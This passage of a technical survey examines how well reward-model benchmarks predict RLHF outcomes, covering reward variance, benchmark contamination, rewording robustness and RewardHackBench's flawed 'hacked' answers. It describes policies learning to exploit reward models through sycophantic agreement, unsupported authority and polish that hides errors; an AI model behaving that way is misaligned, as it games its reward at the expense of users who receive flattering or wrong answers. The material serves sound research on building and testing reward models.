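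They then used each reward model to select among 16 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different problems, and compared the results with the models' scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and their own test. For code, scores on their own test correlated most strongly with the results, by both r² and rank. This finding is encouraging because the problems were new, the subject was different and the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

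For safety, the r² between their test and the best-of-16 results was not statistically significant, so with nine reward models it was probably below 0.44. The rank correlation was above 0.6, which was higher than for the other two benchmarks, and RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. But if there were no relationship, nine models would still produce a rank correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction about 9% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that their findings generalize to other domains, but the code results support this much better than the safety results do.

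They attribute the weak r² to the language model's unstable judgments of the selected answers. The evaluation also used only 200 prompts, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about three points. GPT-4o mini judged both the test answers and the selected ones, and any mistakes it made consistently in both sets should have raised the correlation, which makes the weak result harder to excuse.

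The choice of answers may also have contributed. Among the safety answers, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 11.6% of the chosen ones and 1.3% of the rejected ones, while a model without safety training wrote 11.3% of the chosen ones and 23.5% of the rejected ones. If we pair answers at random in the published proportions, a rule based only on which model wrote each answer would rank about 69% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 58% for code and 61% for mathematics. Capable models seldom give unsafe answers, so a builder who wants three unsafe answers per prompt has to rely on a few permissive models, which makes the source of an answer a clue to its label.

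## When a benchmark score fails to predict reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested most benchmarks against best-of-n because it needs no training run. The results carry over only partly to reinforcement learning. In Wen and Lou's experiments, for example, accuracy predicted results less well for PPO than for best-of-n. One reason is that best-of-n and PPO use different information from the same scores.

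For best-of-n only the order of the scores matters, so no reward model can select better answers than one that ranks every answer correctly, however small the gaps between its scores. PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called *policy gradient methods*, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average score fastest. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each possible answer, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The logit of answer y then changes at this rate:

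π(y) × (r(y) − V)

V is the average score of the policy's current answers. Training makes an answer more likely only if it scores above V, and does so faster if it scores far above V and the policy already gives it often. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure how far an answer scores above V or how often the policy gives it.

### RewardBench 2 with best-of-16 and with PPO

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, with both methods. For best-of-n, they collected 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts came from seven test sets, including mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted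 the results best, and those in Focus and Ties less well.

The researchers also tried generating the answers with stronger models. Those models were right so often that a reward model's choice of answer mattered much less. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that still makes many mistakes.

For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

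| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like those used for PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

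The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. One that scored 22.1, close to the 25 expected from guessing, did not change the policy's performance, and one that scored 6.1 made it much worse. But for scores between 49.8 and 68.5, PPO results did not visibly vary with the benchmark score. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score's correlation is −0.26 with the PPO result and 0.71 with the best-of-16 result.

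Part of this plateau may come from how the researchers measured the results. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several training runs with different settings. A policy that peaked at 60 and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at 60, so this method hides overoptimization that a better reward model might prevent.

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the smallest gains in reinforcement learning. Comparing two of them isolates the effect of the model each was built on, because they share the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data). The one built on Tulu scored 68.0 on the benchmark and raised the policy to 60.4. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6 but raised the policy only to 54.5. With best-of-16, the Llama-based model did better by 2.6 points. Without the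 three reward models with reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.65 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. The mismatch in their experiment was small, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The researchers used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so they did not test an unrelated model family. A mismatch in training prompts lowered performance less, by about two or three points.

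Other benchmarks have the same problem. The three Llama-based models also have the highest scores of the 17 on the original RewardBench and are among the highest on RM-Bench and PPE.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies *reward variance* as a property that accuracy does not measure. It is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers a given policy writes to a prompt. If the variance is low, every answer scores close to the average, so the term r(y) − V is small for all of them and the policy hardly changes.

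Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair and a poor answer to a prompt equally often, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. It almost never writes gibberish. Two invented reward models score these answers as follows:

| | Good | Fair | Poor | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 6 of 6 | 0.00007 |
| Wide model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 5 of 6 | 0.19 |

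The flat model uses nearly its whole scale to separate gibberish from everything else. It is the better choice for best-of-4, with an average true quality of 0.90 against 0.81 for the wide model, which picks poor answers over fair ones. But the wide model is better under policy gradient. According to the formula for the logits, true quality initially rises at a rate of 0.044 with the wide model, about 40 times the rate of 0.001 with the flat one.

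A KL penalty turns this delay into a permanent loss. With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the optimal policy under the flat model gives the good answer only 40% of the time and the poor one 27%. Under the wide model, it gives the good answer almost every time.

A developer could multiply the flat model's scores by 50, but that would also multiply its scores on other prompts, where the gaps may already be wide. Rescaling the scores for each prompt separately works better. GRPO, another policy gradient method, usually divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. In the example, that would put the flat model ahead, with an initial rate of 0.14 against 0.10. With real reward models, the division also magnifies any noise in the small gaps. The effect of low variance therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward model.

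Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the slowdown. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the first updates small. Razin and colleagues also prove that the updates cannot grow quickly, because the quantities that control their growth are small too.

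They also prove, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, that from any starting policy some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it fast. The fast one gives a high score to a single good answer and misranks nearly everything else. They further prove that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy, because a reward model may give well-separated scores to one policy's answers but not to another's. This might explain the weak results of the Llama-based reward models, but the PPO experiments don't establish it.

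### Reward variance in real training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. ArmoRM served as the gold model. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by taking the gold model's scores and squeezing them together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances:

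| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

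Gold reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, it rose faster with one of the trained reward models than with direct training on the gold reward.

Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers, the kind of accuracy that a public benchmark measures. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is largely due to the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, and they note that this correlation isn't always negative.

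In the table, ranking the five trained reward models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so we can't tell from these five which of the two matters. The squeezed model does separate the two, but it is artificial. The safer conclusion from the five is that testing on another model's answers can mislead, since the reward model that was least accurate on the policy's answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's.

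High variance isn't enough either. The researchers also trained several policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring one, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise as much. The reward model that raised gold reward the most differed from policy to policy and was not necessarily the most accurate.

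Reward model accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also treats all wrong rankings as equally bad. Some of the same researchers examined this assumption in a later paper. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort the errors in a reward model's scores by their effect on policy gradient training:

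| Error in the score | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy learns to give the bad answer |
| A bad but common answer scores above average, though below the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer's score is wrong but below the policy's average score | Usually benign: the policy moves away from the answer anyway |
| An answer's score is wrong, but the policy almost never gives the answer | Benign for a limited time |
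| A mediocre but common answer scores too low | Can be beneficial: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

To see how an error can help, suppose a policy gives the best answer to a prompt 1% of the time and a mediocre answer 19% of the time. The remaining 80% is spread evenly over 80 bad answers. The true scores are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the bad ones, the same values that Shang and colleagues use in their simulations, so the average is −0.64. The logits then change at these rates:

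- Best answer: 0.01 × (1 + 0.64) = 0.016
- Mediocre answer: 0.19 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 0.27

The mediocre answer's logit grows 17 times as fast as the best answer's because the policy gives the mediocre answer more often. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer's probability falls at first. If a faulty reward model instead gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and its probability rises from the start.

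Shang and colleagues prove that training can lose an arbitrarily long time on the mediocre answer if the best answer is initially rare enough. Their main proof assumes that raising one answer's probability has no direct effect on the logits of the others. In a real language model, similar answers share parameters, and Shang and colleagues show that learning a mediocre answer need not block a better one that resembles it.

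The benefit also depends on how long training lasts. In the example with 80 bad answers, the faulty scores slightly reduce true quality at first, because the policy gives up a decent answer before it has learned the best one. A developer with a small training budget would be better off with the correct scores.

The researchers observed the same problem in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two requirements at once, where one requirement might be to start the answer with a verb. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes led it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. However, half rewards sometimes worked well even when one requirement was much harder.

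Score errors on rare answers can still be harmful, because optimization can make rare answers common. The theorem behind the claim that they are benign guarantees that the policy stays close to the one that correct scores would produce, but only if the affected answers start with a probability below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With answer features of length 1 and the largest possible score error, the limit for keeping the two policies within 1% of each other is about one in two million for one unit of training time and about one in 50 billion for two. The invented references in the bridge example started at 2%, so the theorem would not apply to them.

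### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn part of this classification into a measure. *Harm-aware accuracy* is strict accuracy with one exception. It also counts a prompt as correct if every rejected answer scores below V, the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt:

highest rejected score < max(chosen score, V)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.0, a rejected answer scores 1.4, and the policy's own answers average 2.0. The ranking is wrong, but training would still move the policy away from the rejected answer, so the prompt counts as correct. If the policy's average were 0.5, the prompt would count as an error. The measure requires a sample of answers from the policy but no new labels.

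This measure gives 100% to a reward model that scores the policy's answers above everything in the benchmark, even if it ranks the benchmark's answers at random. The policy's answers could score that high if the benchmark's answers came from weaker models, or if the reward model rewarded the policy's style. The measure also doesn't account for the chosen answer, which training discourages too if it scores below average.

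To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each pairing three times. They compared how the reward models ranked by accuracy with the average gains in gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with the gains than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the best harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

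Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation of 0.4 would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so even the best result for any single policy is weak evidence. The conditions also favored a strong correlation, because the researchers measured accuracy on the prompts used for training, with labels from the same gold model they used to measure the gains. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, it predicted the gains much less well.

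Shang and colleagues suspect that better versions of accuracy won't solve the problem. Rankings contain little information about how much better one answer is than another, and a benchmark's prompts and answers often differ from those that matter in training.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative judge writes out its reasons, which gives a benchmark something to check besides the verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that looked interchangeable. RRM-32B is a language model trained specifically for judging, and Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose one. Their accuracies on pairs from three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points:

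| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy, PPE | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, PPE | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The researchers used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the other model's also received −1. Reward rose steadily with both judges, but on separate tests of science, mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with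 RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to *spurious correctness*, the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset after a failed presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the worse one gives a clinical account of anxiety. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullets gets the pair right, but during training it would reward bullets whether or not the answer is sympathetic. Text gaps cause the same problem in benchmarks for ordinary reward models, but with a judge, researchers can detect it by reading the written reasons, without a new set of answers.

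To detect such cases, Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3 it summarizes human annotators' comments, and for the other two benchmarks it explains the correct label, which it is given. Gemini then checks whether the judge's reasons include the decisive points of the reference. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gives the correct verdict for 74.7% of pairs, but 59% of those verdicts lack matching reasons, so its fidelity score is 30.6%. Qwen3-14B scores 44.5%.

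The fidelity score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy had only 0.22 to 0.38. These correlations come from just seven judges, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the difference. Recalculating them from the published results for the other six gives:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 7 judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, 7 judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
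|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better, but six judges are too few to establish the smaller difference. The experiment shows that one judge with ordinary accuracy can lead to a collapse and that checking its reasons would have given a warning, but not that accuracy is generally a poor predictor for judges.

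Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways, rewarding either all correct verdicts or only those with matching reasons. Rewarding all correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Requiring matching reasons lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. Policies trained with the first judge averaged 59.4 across eight tests, and those trained with the second averaged 61.7. The difference was similar with an 8-billion-parameter judge, at 57.6 against 59.7. Part of the advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge, since Gemini wrote the reference explanations for this training too.

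The check also depends heavily on Gemini in other ways. Gemini is told to justify whatever label it is given, so it will also justify a wrong one. A judge that gives a valid reason missing from Gemini's explanation is counted as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested, at 1.6% to 5.6%, which may partly reflect agreement with its own explanations. People checked only 53 of Gemini's decisions, all about Qwen3-14B, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90. A judge's written reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

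### A test of personal preferences with six reward models

With only a few reward models, a high or low correlation can depend on a single model. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants, using 2,830 pairs of answers. Each question comes with a list of points that matter to the person who asked it. A language model wrote the chosen answer to cover these points and the rejected answer to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The answers differed mainly in how well they served the user, with average ratings near 4.9 out of 5 for the chosen answers and 1.5 for the rejected ones.

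The researchers then used six reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, both for best-of-16 and for PPO. A larger language model graded the results against each user's list. Before training, the policy's average grade was 0.136:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
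| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older benchmarks of personal preferences, it was at most 0.14. With six reward models, a correlation of 0.37 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance about half the time, yet Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of training results. Their confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow, based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, but precise accuracies don't make up for having only six reward models.

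The low correlation comes mostly from InternLM2-1.8B, which has the lowest accuracy but the second-best results with both methods. Without it, the rank correlation for PPO would be 0.90. One possible explanation is that the answers in each benchmark pair are equal in general quality by design, whereas answers from such a small policy probably vary a lot in quality. A reward model could then improve the policy without recognizing any personal preference.

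PPO ran without a KL penalty here, and two of the six reward models left the policy worse than before training. All six improved the answers when used for best-of-16 selection, so a reward model that helps select answers can still be harmful for training.

### Reading a benchmark together with the training set-up

Malik and colleagues conclude from their PPO results that high benchmark accuracy is necessary for good reinforcement learning results but doesn't guarantee them, so developers should interpret a score in light of their own training set-up. They advise applying a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than using the published reward model directly.

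The RewardBench 2 experiments support the advice about lineage. The same recipe raised the policy to only 54.5 when applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but to 60.4 when applied to Tulu. The experiments don't show that a better recipe produces a better policy, however. Adding a second preference dataset to the Tulu-based reward models raised their RewardBench 2 scores from about 60 to 68, while the PPO results stayed close to 60. Once lineage and prompts matched, the benchmark was useful for ruling out bad reward models but not for choosing among good ones.

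Calling accuracy a general prerequisite is also too strong. The evidence for a minimum accuracy comes mainly from three reward models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels. InternLM2-1.8B got 48.5% of the arts and entertainment pairs right in Personalized RewardBench, slightly below chance, yet PPO with its scores more than doubled the policy's grade in that subject. A reward model needs to be accurate on the differences that occur among the policy's own answers, and a public benchmark may measure accuracy on other differences.

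The training set-up can be blamed for any failed prediction after the fact, so this explanation is useful only if it comes with conditions that a developer can check before training. The experiments suggest several: whether the reward model and policy share a lineage, whether their training prompts are similar, how accurately the reward model ranks the policy's own answers, and how widely it spreads their scores. The last of these, reward variance, is the easiest to measure on a new policy because it requires several answers per prompt but no labels. Measuring accuracy on the policy's answers does require labels, but a few hundred pairs would be enough to identify a reward model that is close to guessing.

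A short trial run tests all these conditions at once, but it favors reward models that improve the policy quickly. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some reward models led in the first epochs, but their gold reward later leveled off or fell.

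## Keeping a benchmark hard to game

When Liu, Yao and colleagues published RM-Bench in 2024, the best reward model averaged 70.1% on it. A year later, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 96.0%, according to the scores that *Patterning in Practice* collects:

| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
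| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

Newer reward models may score higher on a public benchmark because they judge answers better. Scores also rise because developers choose training methods that do well on the benchmark, and because its prompts end up in training data. Meanwhile, the policies optimized against reward models write answers that look less and less like the ones in the benchmark.

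### Tuning to a benchmark

Developers can tune a reward model to a benchmark without cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score in RewardBench 2's precise instruction following domain, where the standard error is nearly four points. If all 20 versions have a true score of 40% and their measured scores vary independently, the winner will score about 47%. Real versions share many errors, so selection usually inflates the score by less, but other developers then copy the winning method and repeat the selection.

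Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves, and they took this as a sign of tuning to the first version. This is plausible, because a score raised by tuning wouldn't carry over to new prompts. But some of their own models had learned from reversed labels and did badly on both benchmarks, which raises the correlation for that group. Outside models also differ more in their training data and in the models they start from, which could lower the correlation for theirs. The weaker agreement is therefore consistent with tuning but doesn't prove it.

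### Benchmark prompts in training data

Nathan Lambert and colleagues warned in the original RewardBench paper that some models might have trained on data from the benchmark's sources. Lambert later reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that several top reward models had trained on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, some of whose prompts shared runs of at least seven words with RewardBench prompts. By his counts, the overlap affected 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts, including 233 of the 447 mathematics problems and 297 of the 984 code problems.

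The copying seems to have been accidental. The prompts came from a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty conversation and letting it write the user's message. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that cleaning reduced the number of training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark from 5,402 to 445, and that reward models retrained on the cleaner data scored higher, although one might expect them to score lower. One explanation is that a prompt alone doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's two answers is better. The cleaning was also incomplete, since 460 benchmark prompts still had a match in the training data.

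Training on a test's answers is more serious. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect on a language model that solves problems, not on a reward model. The model averaged 53.3% when trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when trained on 15,000 clean examples. For a reward model, the equivalent would be training on the benchmark's labeled pairs.

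Matching runs of words catches only literal copies. Zhilin Wang (2025) notes in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a language model can easily paraphrase a prompt, and that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can also hide a match. Wang therefore tested for overfitting by editing JudgeBench, a set of paired right and wrong answers. It includes 154 knowledge questions that tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times. Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect which answer is right. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, but by only 4.6 to 5.9 points for four other Skywork models.

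This suggests that the model had learned something specific to the test's format, but the extra loss is only about 13 questions, and Wang calls the test imperfect. Other evidence suggests that the newer models really did improve. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the series leads on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, whose data had been public for only about a month. The developers released the models but not the training data, so outsiders can't settle the question.

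### New prompts and private tests

The most direct protection against contamination is to use prompts that nobody has published. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took most prompts from unreleased conversations that users had agreed to share. They also checked all the prompts against twenty common language model tests and made sure that none overlapped.

Real conversations need this check too, because users paste test questions into chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists an overlap between existing safety tests and WildChat, a collection of such conversations. If a benchmark shares questions with the tests used on finished policies, the two results may agree partly because the questions are the same, which is also the concern with Kim and colleagues' reuse of MATH500.

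Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in training data. Wang suggests keeping some test data private, and labeling each reward model on a public leaderboard by whether its developer has released the training data. Keeping test data private would make it much harder to copy, though a developer who can submit many versions can still tune to the reported scores. It would also prevent outsiders from finding faults in the private data. Researchers discovered the length differences in RewardBench's mathematics pairs because they could read the pairs.

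### Rewording that should not change the ranking

Another approach is to change the wording or formatting of existing items. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Some add spaces around punctuation or put the text in quotation marks. Others introduce typing errors, paraphrase the text, or translate it into Spanish and back. Most change both answers in the same way, so a reward model that ranked the pair correctly before should still do so. The benchmark measures how much accuracy drops after these changes.

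The researchers tested seven reward models that output scores and three generative judges, all near the top of RewardBench. Accuracy fell substantially for all kinds of model, sometimes to below 50%. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations, although some reshuffling is expected among models with similar scores.

The correct and wrong solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs also differ in format. Every correct solution presents its result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy in one case fell from above 95% to 73%. Even the 73% may overstate mathematical ability, because the human and machine solutions still differ in length after the swap.

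The researchers also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. For an answer y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, its loss was:

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the rating, and the second penalizes giving the paraphrase a different score. These are the accuracies of an ordinary reward model and the one trained with paraphrases:

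| RewardBench section | Ordinary, original items | Ordinary, transformed items | With paraphrases, original items | With paraphrases, transformed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The ordinary model scores higher in every section on the original items, but the model trained with paraphrases scores higher in three of the four sections on transformed items. When each model selected the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's selections in up to 59% of comparisons. RewardBench would thus have favored the less useful model. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so some of the advantage may come from preferences that the judge and the paraphrase-trained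 model share.

### Testing whether a drop is real

A drop in accuracy can be due to chance, and accuracy doesn't change at all when a reward model becomes less certain but keeps the same ranking. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure changes in confidence, the probability σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). For each pair, they subtract the confidence after a transformation from the confidence before it. They then compute:

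effect size = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

t = effect size × √(number of pairs)

Suppose that confidence falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, over 129 pairs. The effect size is then 0.25 and t is 2.84. To find out how often chance would produce a t at least this large, the researchers flip the sign of each difference at random, recompute t, and repeat this many times. If c of B random versions reach the observed t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), which would be about 0.003 here.

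Testing 26 reward models on ten transformations takes 260 such tests, and about 13 would give p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no model had a weakness. Zang and colleagues limit these false alarms with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The standard procedure sorts L p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/L, and counts the k lowest values as significant. Their version also adjusts the threshold for groups of related tests.

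The published results show at least one significant loss of confidence on RM-Bench's chat pairs for 22 of the 26 reward models, although the paper's text gives the number as 21. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the answers reduced confidence the most. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, had effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.55 for these two changes. Most models were much more stable in mathematics and code than in chat and safety.

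A model that assigned random scores could pass this audit, because its average confidence would be 50% before and after every transformation and so would show no systematic loss. The audit is useful only together with a measure of accuracy.

To see whether the losses matter in training, the researchers chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. With each, they used PPO to train one policy on clean data and another on transformed data, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The policy trained on transformed data tended to do worse against the other when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. The comparison also doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy, only how much the transformations harm training with each one.

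### Good answers against answers with a known flaw

Rewording tests whether a reward model is robust to irrelevant changes, while RewardHackBench, which *HARVE* introduces, tests whether it detects flaws. Each of the benchmark's 1,203 pairs contains a good answer and a "hacked" one with one of 13 types of flaw. These fall into five groups: unsupported claims of authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question, and polish that hides errors.

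Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed all the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The hacked answers are on average only 1% longer, so length is a weak clue to which answer is hacked. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard section and had been public since 2024, so models could already have been tuned to a third of the benchmark.

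These are the rates at which five of the eight tested models scored the good answer higher, in percent:

| Reward model | Authority | Reasoning | Agreement | Off-topic | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 57 | 74 | 83 | 52 | 76 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 90 | 66 | 63 | 52 | 79 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 84 | 65 | 89 | 80 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 84 | 86 | 92 | 84 |
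| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 84 | 81 | 83 | 67 | 88 |

The first two models have similar averages, 67.5% and 70.0%, but nearly opposite weaknesses. Policies trained against them would probably learn different faults, so the separate rates are more useful than the average.

The paper also shows how quickly a reward model can improve on a known list of flaws. A reward model's last layer computes the score by multiplying the model's internal representation of an answer by a fixed set of weights. The researchers took training pairs the model had scored wrongly, averaged the difference between its representations of the hacked and good answers, and made the weights less sensitive to that difference. This required only about 20 training pairs per flaw and no retraining. On new pairs with the three or four targeted flaws, the eight models improved by 15 to 36 points. On the remaining flaws, the changes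 ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. A high score after such a repair therefore reflects real improvement on the targeted flaws, but it is weak evidence about flaws missing from the list.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

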